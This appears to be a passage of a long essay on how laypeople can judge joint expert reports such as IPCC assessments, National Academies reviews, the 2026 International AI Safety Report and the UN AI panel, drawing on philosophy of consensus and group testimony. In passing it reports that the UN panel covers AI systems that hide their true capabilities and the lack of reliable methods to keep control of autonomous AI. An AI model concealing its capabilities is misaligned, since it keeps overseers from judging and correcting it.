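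A reader can still learn something from what the experts agreed to write. If the evidence that people were warming the planet had been poor, IPCC authors would still have produced a report in 2007, but they would have had trouble agreeing on a probability of 90% and would have settled on a weaker claim. A claim in a joint report is good evidence to the extent that its authors would have struggled to agree on it if it were false.

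By this test, the sentences in a single report vary a great deal. The UN panel's members agreed, for example, that the gap between what AI can do and people's ability to manage its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". People who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand and people who put it at one in five could both accept that wording. A reader can infer from their agreement that few of the members think catastrophe impossible, which is useful but does little to settle the argument between Hinton and LeCun. The members also agreed that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. Anyone who thinks the problem is mostly solved would find that harder to accept, so agreement on it is better evidence.

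A joint text also removes a useful clue by hiding whether a few experts disagree. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that laypeople should often be more confident in a theory when a few experts reject it than when none do. His example is a survey of climate papers in which 97.1% of those that took a position endorsed human-caused warming. If the figure had been 100%, a layperson would have had more reason to suspect that most of the experts had just followed the majority. Scientists sometimes do this. In the early 1900s, several French physicists reported seeing "N-rays", a form of radiation that did not exist, after the eminent René Blondlot announced that he had discovered it.

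For example, suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that Ann and her four colleagues judge the claim independently and that her colleagues copy her. If all five endorse the claim, copying is a good explanation for their agreement, so the odds that the claim is true rise only to about 5.6 to 1, or 85%. If four endorse it and one rejects it, her colleagues can't all have copied her, so the odds rise to 64 to 1, or over 98%.

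Dellsén does not apply this to questions experts could hardly get wrong, such as whether the Earth is round. But it does apply to most of the questions assessment bodies are asked, and a reader who sees only the agreed text cannot tell whether the experts were five to nothing or four to one in favour.

### Miller's and Stegenga's criteria

Laypeople could use a way to tell which expert agreements deserve weight. In *Scientific Consensus and Expert Testimony in Courts*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that a consensus is a reason to believe something only when shared knowledge best explains the consensus. The experts might instead have agreed by luck, because they share an error they have no means of noticing, or for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as protecting their status or funding by speaking with one voice.

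Miller proposes three conditions for ruling these explanations out. One is "social calibration", which means that the experts must use words in the same way and share basic assumptions and standards of evidence, so that their agreement is more than verbal. Another is "apparent consilience", which means that different kinds of evidence, such as animal and human studies, must appear to support the same conclusion. The third is social diversity, which he illustrates with an imagined consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. The consensus is backed by several kinds of study, but every scientist involved has financial ties to the tobacco industry. Few people who learned of those ties would still think that knowledge was the best explanation for the consensus.

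Miller thinks judges and juries can apply these conditions because they concern the state of a scientific community rather than the science itself. His main case is a series of American lawsuits in the 1980s and 1990s over Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy that some parents blamed for birth defects. Scientists came to agree that it was safe, and the courts deferred to them. But the agreement depended on giving studies of human populations priority over animal and laboratory studies, some of which pointed the other way, and one of the experts' main disagreements was whether to do that. Historians of the case have also argued that the courts helped create the consensus they later relied on. Miller concludes that the courts had no good reason to defer to that consensus. He does not conclude that the drug was dangerous, since the scientists could have been right even though their agreement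 was poor evidence of it.

Stegenga (2014), in *Three Criteria for Consensus Conferences*, asks how to judge meetings where experts try to reach agreement. Such a meeting is hard to judge by whether its answer was right, because anyone with another way to find the answer would not have needed the meeting. He suggests three more modest standards. The experts should consider all the available evidence (inclusivity). They should judge it in several relevant ways, including how good each study is and how closely it bears on the question (evidential complexity). Their opinions should also end up closer together (constraint), though this is worth nothing alone, because a conference could achieve it by adopting the views of its oldest member.

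Agreement is also the hardest of the three to achieve honestly. In 2006 Canada's public health agency brought experts together for two days to settle whether influenza spreads mainly by touch or through the air. Many infectious-disease doctors favoured touch, based on their clinical experience, while occupational health experts cited animal experiments, mathematical models and outbreaks on aeroplanes. The group considered plenty of evidence and criticised it from several sides, but did not agree. Neither did experts at similar meetings in Britain and the United States and at the World Health Organization. Stegenga also describes a 1950s panel of American geneticists who announced an agreement about radiation that they had not really reached.

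The IPCC does well by both philosophers' standards, at least on the cause of global warming. Its authors share the same physics, draw on many kinds of evidence and come from all over the world. Stegenga mentions the IPCC in a footnote as a possible example of experts achieving constraint even though their evidence conflicted. The IPCC would do less well on a narrower question, such as future rainfall in one small region, where there may be only a few studies and a few people competent to read them. The criteria apply to individual findings rather than to assessment bodies, so the same report can meet them for some findings and fail them for others.

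This is even more true of the US National Academies, which appoint a new committee for each question. A precise statement of task helps with social calibration, because members at least know they are answering the same question, but it can also limit the evidence they consider. An agency often commissions a study because the science is unsettled, so many committees are in the same position as the influenza experts in Canada.

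The two AI reports have the most trouble with calibration. Miller expects experts to share standard examples of what counts as good evidence for a claim. AI researchers have many such examples for measuring what a system can do, but hardly any for estimating whether people will lose control of it. Hinton and LeCun drew opposite lessons from the same break-in at Hugging Face, as people tend to do when they share no standard for interpreting evidence.

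Independent lines of evidence agree more on some topics than on others. They mostly agree about AI capabilities. The UN panel reports that the best score on one difficult set of mathematics problems rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, and other tests show similar gains. Findings on jobs are mixed, with one American study showing a 15% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect.

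The AI bodies may meet Stegenga's inclusivity criterion and still miss a lot of evidence, because the criterion covers only available evidence. AI companies do most of their own safety testing, and according to the UN panel, governments mostly see the results that companies choose to share. The panel's mandate also excludes military uses of AI, and with them some of the risk from chemical and biological weapons, so readers can't get a full account of AI's dangers from the panel.

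The International AI Safety Report considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically, which rules out almost nothing. By July, the UN panel could at least report that progress had not slowed so far.

Stegenga repeats the philosopher Miriam Solomon's argument that consensus conferences achieve nothing. If experts already agree, a conference cannot bring about their agreement, and if the evidence is still too contentious, it will fail. This is a good argument about what such meetings do for science, but it does less to undermine assessment bodies as sources for laypeople. Climate scientists who agreed with each other in 2007 already knew that they did, but most of their readers needed the IPCC to tell them.

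Of the AI bodies, the UN panel has the better claim to social diversity. It covers every region and, according to the United Nations, drew applicants from more than 140 countries. Only two members are from the United States and two from China, the countries whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Stegenga warns that diversity makes constraint harder to achieve. Agreement on something definite is therefore worth more when it comes from a very mixed group. But a mixed group with a deadline can also agree by being vague, and vague agreement fails Miller's calibration test.

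### How independent are the two AI reports?

According to both AI reports, AI is improving quickly, evidence about its risks arrives slowly, and governments that wait for proof may act too late. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) called this the "evidence dilemma" in February, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) used the same phrase in July.

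The two international bodies are only partly independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Besides Bengio, who leads both, three members of the UN panel had a part in his report. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to the advisory panel, according to the list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page in July 2025. The UN's nominee on the same list was Amandeep Gill, the official who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. The UN panel also cites Bengio's report, listing it twice in its references. The two groups are very unlikely to have come up with the term "evidence dilemma" separately.

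Still, 36 of the UN panel's 40 members are not on that 2025 list or named in Bengio's report as writers, advisers or reviewers. They could have objected to anything they thought he got wrong. They also cover subjects that his team left out or treated briefly, such as children's rights, and on those subjects a reader has only one report.

The earlier arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much the overlap weakens the evidence from agreement. If each report counts as a single source that is right 80% of the time, agreement between two independent reports would give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, that they are right. If the UN panel had a 50% chance of copying Bengio's report on a given point, the odds would be 6 to 1, or 86%. If it always copied, the probability would be 80%, the same as for one report. Nobody knows the true chance of copying, and it surely differs from claim to claim. It is probably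 high for the general diagnosis, where the wording matches, and much lower for topics on which other members of the UN panel are the specialists.

Readers should be similarly cautious about long lists of contributors. Many of the nominees to Bengio's advisory panel were not AI researchers. In July 2025 they included France's national coordinator for AI, the chief technology officer of Sony, a legal expert from the office of Italy's prime minister and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. These people can give valuable comments on a draft, but a lawyer's lack of objection to a paragraph about biological weapons shouldn't count as another biologist's approval.

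### Whose word is it?

Even if the authors were fully independent, a reader might ask who is vouching for the report. Philosophers use the term "group testimony" for a statement made in a group's name, and they disagree about how such a statement relates to what the group's members think.

The simplest account of a group's view, that it is the sum of its members' beliefs, fits badly with the way committees write. On this account, "the panel holds that AI will cut employment" means that all or most of the panel's members believe it will. People usually read a poll this way, and most readers probably read a committee's report this way too. Suppose three authors must decide whether AI systems could help a novice make a weapon and whether current safeguards would fail to stop it. Ann believes both claims, Ben believes only that the systems could help, and Carla believes only that the safeguards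 would fail. If they vote on the report chapter by chapter, each claim passes by two to one. The report will then make both claims, although only Ann believes both.

Miller adopts an account from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert that can handle such cases. On her account, a group believes something when its members have jointly committed to upholding it as a body. They need not believe it individually, but they have to endorse it when they act together and defend it when they speak for the group. This is often called joint acceptance. Ben and Carla can accept the warning in this way because they took part in a fair procedure that led to it, much as ministers defend a cabinet decision they argued against.

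John Beatty and Alfred Moore applied the idea to panels of experts. In their view, members of a good panel discuss the question until everyone, even those who still think the position mistaken, is willing to let it stand as the group's. They think readers should ask how good the discussion was, and that one sign of a good discussion is a minority that says openly that it still disagrees but got a fair hearing. Gilbert's theory describes what it is for a group to hold a view, and Beatty and Moore add a claim about when outsiders should respect that view.

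The disclaimers in the AI reports make much more sense on these accounts than on the simple one. According to Bengio and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report need not represent the views of its chair, of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of any government that supported it. This disclaimer would be odd if group testimony were the sum of members' beliefs, because it allows for sentences that nobody involved believes. It is reasonable as a notice that the writers have let the text stand, and it means that people who disagree with a sentence don't have to resign over it.

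The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI commit themselves to slightly more. They affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings (presumably they meant "unanimous"), and they expect no member to endorse every point. So a reader may assume that most members believe most of the report. But the reader can't tell which points any member would reject, or how many members support a particular finding, such as one on the risk of losing control of AI.

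The National Academies endorse their committees' reports, so the institution vouches for each report as a whole. The IPCC's summaries are the clearest case of joint acceptance. A delegate who approves a line about ocean chemistry agrees to let it stand, which doesn't imply that the delegate's government has beliefs about the subject.

Experts let a text stand for many reasons. They may have heard a good answer to their objection, or they may be tired, loyal to a colleague, or keen to publish before a summit. Gilbert's account counts the result as group belief either way, so Miller's worry about agreement formed for the wrong reasons applies here. A reader of the finished text usually can't tell why the experts let it stand.

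### Where individual experts come back in

A joint report relieves laypeople of one task: deciding whether Hinton or LeCun is the better judge of AI before they can learn anything about it. On questions where many kinds of evidence agree, such as the cause of global warming, no single scientist's word matters much, and the case would be almost unchanged if any one IPCC author turned out to be a fraud.

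Elsewhere the reader still relies on individuals, often those cited in the footnotes. The UN panel states that AI developers are reportedly using AI to write 75% of their new code. Its only source is a blog post by Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, about his own company's progress. The panel was right to write "reportedly", but a reader who trusts the figure is trusting Pichai, who has products to sell. The panel's 40 signatures do not make the figure more reliable unless some of the signatories checked it. The panel also cites an article that Schölkopf co-wrote for its observation that AI can produce fluent text more easily than factual text. He is a leading researcher and the point is probably correct, but the panel is again passing on the word of one or two people.

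Committee members also rely on individual experts. The UN panel includes specialists in robotics, language, medicine and childhood, and most of its members cannot check the passage on AI systems that hide their true capabilities. They presumably accepted it because they trusted the colleagues who wrote it. Those colleagues may be only three or four people, and the passage does not name them.

The reader has therefore let someone else choose the experts. This often works well, because scientists who work together for months can find out who knows the subject and who is bluffing, the skill that made copying worth something in the reply to Goldman. But it works only if the people who appointed the panel chose members with different views, if members could object without being penalized, and if they read each other's chapters with some suspicion. A layperson who relies on a joint report is trusting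 that these conditions were met, instead of trusting Bengio or LeCun. Because Bengio leads both AI reports, some readers will feel that they are still trusting him, and they are partly right about catastrophic risk.

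## How can a layperson tell whether the body itself deserves trust?

If readers have to trust the people who chose a report's authors, they also have to trust whoever chose those people. Someone who doubts an IPCC chapter can ask about the Bureau that selected its writers, and then about the governments that elected the Bureau. Philosophers call this a regress. If readers' only reason to trust each person is the word of another, they never reach anything they know first-hand.

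The regress can stop at something a layperson can check without understanding the science. In Goldman's example, an astronomer predicts an eclipse, and a layperson can see whether it happens on the predicted day. An assessment body has rules, accounts, a list of members and a track record, and much of this is public.

### Is one institution easier to judge than many experts?

In some respects, an assessment body is easier to check than the people behind its reports. Vetting everyone behind an IPCC report would mean looking into hundreds of careers, but a reader can read the IPCC's procedures in an afternoon and compare them with what it does. The published review comments make the comparison easier.

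An institution also lasts longer than its committees, so it has time to build a track record. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected that unchecked emissions would warm the world by about 0.3°C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C. The actual rate since then has been a little over 0.2°C per decade, near the bottom of the range, partly because some emissions grew more slowly than the projection assumed. That is a respectable result for a forecast made 36 years ago, and anyone can check it against the temperature record.

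A body's track record belongs to the institution, but most of the people who earned it have retired. This matters even more for the National Academies, which appoint a new committee for every question, so a sound report on vaccines is weak evidence that a later one on climate will be sound. Public review records can also be too long to use. IPCC reviewers submit tens of thousands of comments on a single report, and a layperson will usually hear about the interesting ones from a journalist or a campaigner, and must then judge that person's honesty too. A bad method of choosing authors also affects every chapter of a report, whereas the mistakes of experts consulted separately may cancel out.

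An institution is probably still easier to judge than an individual expert, because critics can point to exactly where in its public record they found something damaging, whereas nobody can look up how carefully Bengio examined Hinton's arguments before agreeing with him.

### Money, errors and critics

Anderson judged individual scientists by their honesty and their willingness to answer to other researchers. A layperson can judge an institution's honesty largely by who funds it and what its authors stand to gain, and its accountability by how it treats reviewers, errors and critics.

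The IPCC depends on voluntary contributions, mostly from governments. The United States has provided about 30% of them over the IPCC's history, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026). The US cut its payments in 2017, and other countries increased theirs. The next year the IPCC published a stark report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, which is some evidence that its largest donor could not use funding to soften its findings.

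The National Academies are more exposed to doubts about their independence. About 85% of their money comes from government sources, as the House Science Committee (2026) noted in a letter questioning their objectivity. In December 2025 the Academies and the Federal Judicial Center, which trains US judges, published a manual on scientific evidence with a chapter on climate science. Pielke (2026) charges in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies* that the lawyer Michael Burger was the chapter's undisclosed author. By Pielke's count, more than 40% of the text in the chapter's sections on extreme weather came from a law review article whose lead author was Burger. Burger also works with the firm that represents most of the American cities and counties suing fossil fuel companies.

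Inside Climate News' *Fossil-Fuel Funded GOP Leaders Claim a Renowned Scientific Institution Has 'Potential Conflicts'* reports that one of the chapter's listed authors denied the charge of ghostwriting. The Judicial Center withdrew the chapter under pressure from Republican officials. The Academies stood by it until August 2026, when they backed down and promised to review their process. Clark's (2026) *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* reports that they did so after President Trump had threatened their funding. If Pielke is right, judges had unknowingly been reading the work of a lawyer with a stake in the matter, and the Academies should have told them. But because the Academies acted only after the threat to their funding, a reader can't tell whether they backed down because the critics had persuaded them or because they feared losing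 the money.

The IPCC's best-known mistake is easier to interpret. Its 2007 report on the effects of climate change said that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which no peer-reviewed study supported. The IPCC's chairman at first scoffed at an Indian study that contradicted the claim. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted the error, and after an outside review it adopted a formal procedure for handling errors and a policy on conflicts of interest. The IPCC was slow to admit the mistake, but it made real reforms, and the claim had no bearing on what causes warming.

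The AI bodies are too new to have much of a record on errors, though Bengio's team published two updates between its first and second editions because the field had moved so fast. Readers of the International AI Safety Report can see who reviewed it, but not which comments the writers rejected. The Academies keep such comments confidential too. One argument for this is that reviewers may write less frankly if they expect opponents to use their comments against the science. E&E News' *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* describes opponents of another Academies study gathering hundreds of emails and other documents from the researchers involved, looking for such material.

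Critics complain most often about who gets chosen to write the assessments. John Christy, an atmospheric scientist in Alabama who disputes mainstream climate science, told Inside Climate News, in *What Top Climate Scientists Think of Trump’s Treaty Withdrawals*, that the IPCC was "designed for a policy outcome", which he said was an end to fossil fuels. He said that as a lead author he had witnessed "the overwhelming bias of those selected as authors". His own selection is slight evidence against the charge, although one sceptic has little influence in a large team.

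The charge of biased selection is hard to test by looking at the IPCC's authors alone. If nearly all of them accept human-caused warming, the selection may have been biased, or it may have been fair and nearly everyone in the field accepts it. A reader needs a measure of the field's opinion that doesn't come from the IPCC. For climate science, the polls and literature surveys that Anderson found suggest that a representative team would include very few people who share Christy's views.

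The International AI Safety Report includes sceptics of catastrophic AI risk among its writers and advisers, although Yann LeCun is not one of them. AI researchers disagree so widely that nobody can say how many sceptics the report would need to represent the field fairly.

### AI companies and the chair

AI companies review the International AI Safety Report and supply much of its evidence. Most readers would be alarmed if tobacco companies did the same for a report on lung cancer. But the AI companies can only comment on the report, and they provide test results that the writers couldn't get elsewhere.

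Companies also gain if investors think their systems are powerful and lose if regulators think they are dangerous, so it is hard to guess which way the companies together would push the text. It is easier to ask of each claim who benefits if people believe it. A company's admission that its system misbehaved in a test deserves more credence than its account of how much work its product saves. Readers can make this judgment only if a report identifies its sources, as the UN panel's did when it cited Google's chief executive on AI-written code.

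Bengio's opinions are a more serious difficulty. He has warned about catastrophic AI for years, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build safer systems. He also has final say over the report's text. To chair a 2025 committee on greenhouse gases, the National Academies chose Shirley Tilghman, a molecular biologist and former president of Princeton whose research had nothing to do with climate. The Academies could choose an outsider because plenty of specialists agreed on the basics. Few people know AI well enough to chair such a report but have no opinion on whether it is dangerous.

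Bengio's views are at least public, which makes them easier to allow for. Readers can look for passages that someone with his views had no particular reason to want, such as the statement that AI progress might plausibly slow before 2030. Where the report matches what he says in interviews, they should look for evidence that doesn't depend on him. The UN panel is only a partial check because he co-chairs it.

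### Two rival reports on greenhouse gases

In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions. In the summer of 2025 the EPA proposed to revoke it, and two groups of American scientists reviewed the evidence and published opposing conclusions seven weeks apart.

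Energy Secretary Chris Wright had assembled five scientists, including Christy and Curry, as the Climate Working Group. In a foreword that Curry (2025) posted on her blog, Wright wrote that media coverage often distorts the science and leaves people with an exaggerated or incomplete view. The Department of Energy (2025) called the group's report a draft and invited comments. According to the department, the five concluded that warming from carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than commonly believed and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. They also found no support in US historical data for claims that hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and droughts have become more frequent or intense.

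The National Academies announced their own review on 7 August and published it on 17 September. Tilghman's committee concluded that the EPA's 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence of current and future harm from human-caused greenhouse gases is "beyond scientific dispute" (National Academies, 2025). It listed trends including more hot extremes, heavier single-day rainfall, rising seas and more severe wildfires. A reader could accept both that list and what the Working Group wrote about hurricanes and tornadoes. The conflict between the two groups was over how much harm the warming does.

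Wright picked his authors shortly after the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the official National Climate Assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). Federal employees reviewed the group's draft, but the government kept the reviewers' names secret until a judge ordered it to disclose them. Records released later show that reviewers inside the Energy Department had called parts of the report "misleading" and "not factual" (Scientific American, 2026).

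Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, and 85 colleagues called the report "not scientifically credible" in a public review he led, and 114 public health researchers filed a similar rebuttal. Some scientists cited in the report also objected. Kristie Ebi, an epidemiologist, said it correctly described her finding that some crops grow faster in air rich in carbon dioxide, but left out her finding that these crops become less nutritious, with about 10% less protein in wheat and rice when carbon dioxide doubles.

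Wright had promised open debate, but his group disbanded. In February 2026, Christy referred a reporter's questions about the report to the Energy Department and the EPA, and the Energy Department did not respond, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*.

The Academies' review had weaknesses too. No agency had asked for it, and the Academies paid for it from their own funds. Daren Bakst (2025) of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that the Academies were trying to influence one particular regulation. He added that their question came partly from the wording of the Clean Air Act, which scientists have no special skill in interpreting. He also pointed out that the public had until 11 September to comment on the committee's membership, so a September report would need its authors to do most of the work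 before their appointments were final. The Academies published the report six days after the comments closed, so Bakst was right, and the comments can't have had much influence on who wrote it.

According to E&E News' *Republicans probe National Academies' 'partisan' climate review*, James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, called the review "a blatant partisan act". He also suspected that the Academies had settled the result in advance. A more innocent explanation for the review's speed is that several members had recently worked on the IPCC's reports or the National Climate Assessment and already knew the literature. Drew Shindell, who had worked on both, said that nobody on the committee disagreed with the overall conclusions. But at least four members had contributed to IPCC reports, so the Academies' agreement with the IPCC is not fully independent.

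The National Academies disclosed their authors' interests in some detail. According to an appendix to their *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025), Arthur Lee, a retired Chevron employee, owned Chevron stock, and John Wall owned stock in Chevron, Shell and the engine maker Cummins. The Academies kept both men because they could not find anyone with equivalent industry experience and no conflict. They also printed biographies showing that one author had research money from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and that several had signed court briefs in favour of climate regulation. The Academies did not class these as conflicts of interest, though a critic reasonably might.

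Lee's agreement is more informative because his shares gave him a reason to resist the conclusion that emissions from fossil fuels harm people. But he had also been a review editor for the IPCC, so the committee's members may have differed more in their interests than in their opinions.

#### The court and the EPA

Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued the government over the Working Group in August 2025. They argued that it was an advisory committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balanced membership and open records. The government replied that the group fell under an exception for people who only exchange information with officials. Judge William Young rejected that defence on 17 September, the day the Academies published their review. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense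 Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he also rejected the idea that the five had written a "mere 'review' of the literature".

E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reported that the government later stopped contesting the claim that it had broken the law on transparency. In his final judgment, on 30 January 2026, Young declared that the group had not been exempt from the Act. He dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the Act. He ruled on how Wright set up and ran the group and did not decide whether its five members were right about the climate.

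The EPA revoked the endangerment finding two weeks later. It had cited the Working Group's report in its proposal, but said in a footnote to the final rule that it was not relying on the report "for any aspect of this final action" because of concerns that commenters had raised. It also set aside the Academies' review. In the rule, the EPA described the repeal as "a matter of statutory interpretation, not scientific analysis" (quoted in E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*). The EPA now argues that the Clean Air Act never gave it the power to set vehicle standards to address global climate change. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) identifies a possible conflict with *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision.

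States, cities and environmental groups have challenged the repeal in court. In July 2026 many of them complained that the EPA had replaced the Working Group's material with a new analysis that used methods and data the agency had not previously disclosed. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes their motion and calls the complaint trivial. Whatever the courts decide, the outcome does not help a layperson choose between the two reports, because the EPA officially relied on neither.

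#### Which differences could a layperson see?

On the day the Academies published, a layperson could have found it hard to tell the two reports apart. The Energy Department had described its Working Group as independent scientists with diverse expertise who had evaluated peer-reviewed research, and it had asked the public for comments. The Academies had deliberated in private and kept their reviewers' comments confidential, so the Working Group might even have looked more open.

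A more useful clue was who picked the authors and why. Wright believed people had an exaggerated view of climate change, and he chose all five authors himself, so they were likely to agree with each other whatever the evidence. The Academies had a motive too, since they were responding to a proposal that many scientists disliked. But their authors included people with oil shares, and one of their reviewers was Tim Gallaudet, who ran the US ocean and weather agency for part of Trump's first term, as E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump* noted.

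Ebi's complaint was another good clue, because a reader who knows nothing about wheat can still understand a scientist's objection that someone quoted only half of her study. The Academies' conclusions also matched those of the IPCC and dozens of other academies, while the Working Group's five authors were almost alone in theirs. Even so, a layperson could not have judged whether the Working Group was right about trends in American hurricanes, and on some narrow points it may have been.

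AI could make rival reports much more common. *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, by Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, describes a scenario in which groups with political agendas use AI to write "shadow versions" of IPCC reports from the same scientific literature. Fluent prose and thousands of references would then be poor evidence of serious work, because anyone could produce them with little effort. Readers would have to rely even more on who took part and whether they had answered their critics.

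### Does government approval add trust or taint it?

The IPCC gives 195 governments a say over every line of its summaries, and its defenders regard this as a strength, although Wright's role in the Working Group seems to be a good argument for keeping governments away from scientific reports. Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton climate scientist who has long worked on IPCC reports, told Harvey and Schonhardt (2026), in *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*, that the IPCC had been "singularly successful" in winning the trust of all governments. Buck and colleagues point out that negotiators at the UN's climate talks do not usually reopen what they have approved in an IPCC summary.

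The main difference is how many governments take part. Wright could appoint five people who shared his doubts, and no one involved had an interest in stopping him. IPCC delegates with opposing interests check one another, though this works better against slanted sentences than against omissions.

Delegates made one such omission in Berlin in April 2014, while approving the summary of an IPCC report on cutting emissions. The draft contained figures that grouped countries by income and showed emissions growing fastest in the upper-middle-income group, which included China. Several developing countries objected, and the delegates removed the figures. The objectors had grounds to object, since other ways of sorting countries, such as by emissions per person, make rich countries look worse. But governments were also negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and the income groups might have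 influenced what each country had to do, so the objectors had a stake in the decision. The figures stayed in the longer report, but a layperson who read only the summary would not have known that anything was missing.

#### The US exit from the IPCC

On 7 January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would leave the IPCC and 65 other international bodies, including the UN's climate treaty, saying they "no longer serve American interests". This is the only official reason for all 66 withdrawals, and it mentions no fault in any IPCC report. Trump has also called climate change a hoax.

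The IPCC replied that participation is voluntary and open to every UN member, with or without a formal announcement. In practice the United States had already left. It missed an IPCC session in early 2025, for the first time since 1988, and then another that October. It stopped funding the IPCC and nominated no authors. A group of American universities nominated 282 scientists in its place, and the IPCC selected 63 of them, according to Harvey and Schonhardt. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from US institutions on the three main reports.

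American scientists will therefore help write the next assessment, but their government will probably have no say in the summaries. Daniele Visioni, a Cornell climate scientist and one of the authors, sees an advantage in this, since the Trump administration can't use the approval sessions to promote fossil fuels. Oppenheimer is less pleased and thinks the IPCC was used to handling governments with such interests.

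For a layperson, the approval will lose some of its value, though probably not much. If American delegates hostile to climate policy had accepted the text after a week of argument, that would have been unusually good evidence that it was fair. But Saudi Arabia and Russia are still members, and they have strong reasons to object to anything unfair to oil and gas producers.

#### American objections to the AI reports

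The United States also declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, though its Commerce Department had been named in the 2025 edition. About 30 countries and international organisations did back it, including China and the European Union. Bengio said American officials had commented on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version, and the Commerce Department did not answer a journalist who asked why. The officials may have disliked the findings, or the refusal may have been part of the general US retreat from international bodies that winter. Without knowing the reason, a reader can't count the refusal as evidence against the report. The other governments' support is weak evidence for it, since none of them had to approve the text.

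The United States did explain its objections at the UN. In February 2026 it requested a recorded vote on appointing the scientific panel on AI, and its representative called the panel and the accompanying Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She cited national sovereignty and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

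The General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. More than a third of the UN's 193 members did not vote, so the wide margin does not show universal support.

Uruguay's representative, speaking for the developing countries and China, regretted that there had been a vote and said that good governance would let poorer countries share in AI's benefits. Spain's representative argued that no state can build the necessary rules alone. These replies partly confirm the American suspicion that many governments want the UN to help govern AI, not just inform them about it. But the panel's mandate is to review research, and it has no power to regulate. The American objection would apply equally if all the panel's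 findings were correct, so it does not help a reader decide whether to believe them.

Ukraine's objection is more useful to a layperson because it is about a particular person. Ukraine's representative said that Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a large state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Readers can look into that claim and watch for the expert's influence on passages where Russia has something to gain.

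Britain voted for the panel but urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling differences of opinion. If they do, readers will be able to check whether the panel follows its own rules, as they already can with the IPCC.

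## How do the IPCC and the national academies report uncertainty and dissent?

The IPCC and the US National Academies already have rules of the kind Britain wanted from the UN panel, but they handle disagreement very differently. IPCC authors grade their main findings with a fixed vocabulary, and each grade partly reflects how much agreement there is. The National Academies ask a committee to agree on a text, and a member who can't accept it may add a signed dissent statement explaining why.

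### The IPCC's scales

The IPCC took 20 years to settle on its calibrated language, a set of fixed terms for degrees of confidence or probability. According to O'Reilly's *Uncertainty* (2022), only Working Group I used such terms in the first assessment, and each working group could still choose its own approach for the 2007 report. An outside review recommended a common standard in 2010. That November, the four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set one out.

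IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding and the degree of agreement about it, and use both ratings to assign a level of confidence. For findings whose uncertainty they can quantify, a separate scale ties words to probabilities.

| Scale | What authors rate | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Its type, amount, quality and consistency | Limited, medium, robust |
| Agreement | The degree of agreement | Low, medium, high |
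| Confidence | How valid the finding is, given the evidence and agreement | Very low, low, medium, high, very high |
| Likelihood | The probability of an event or outcome | Exceptionally unlikely (0–1%), very unlikely (0–10%), unlikely (0–33%), about as likely as not (33–66%), likely (66–100%), very likely (90–100%), virtually certain (99–100%) |

The "likely" range extends to 100%, so any outcome that is "very likely" is also "likely". But readers can guess that authors who wrote only "likely" did not feel able to put the probability at 90% or more. Authors may also use a few extra terms, such as "extremely likely" for at least 95%.

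More evidence or agreement should raise confidence, but no formula links them, and authors may assign different levels of confidence to the same pair of ratings in different cases. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report those two ratings and leave confidence out. They should also avoid "about as likely as not" when they don't know the odds. The phrase implies roughly even odds, as in a coin toss, so it would be misleading for an ice sheet whose behaviour nobody understands.

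In 2019, for example, the IPCC reported that the extent of Arctic sea ice had "very likely decreased for all months of the year" since 1979. It probably judged the evidence robust and agreement high, because satellites have observed the ice throughout that period and different analyses of the data show the same decline. That would justify high or very high confidence. The IPCC could also estimate a probability from the measurements for each month and their margins of error, and "very likely" means that this probability was at least 90%. It did not need to add a level of confidence, because the IPCC's guidance note reserves likelihood terms for findings in which confidence is already high or very high.

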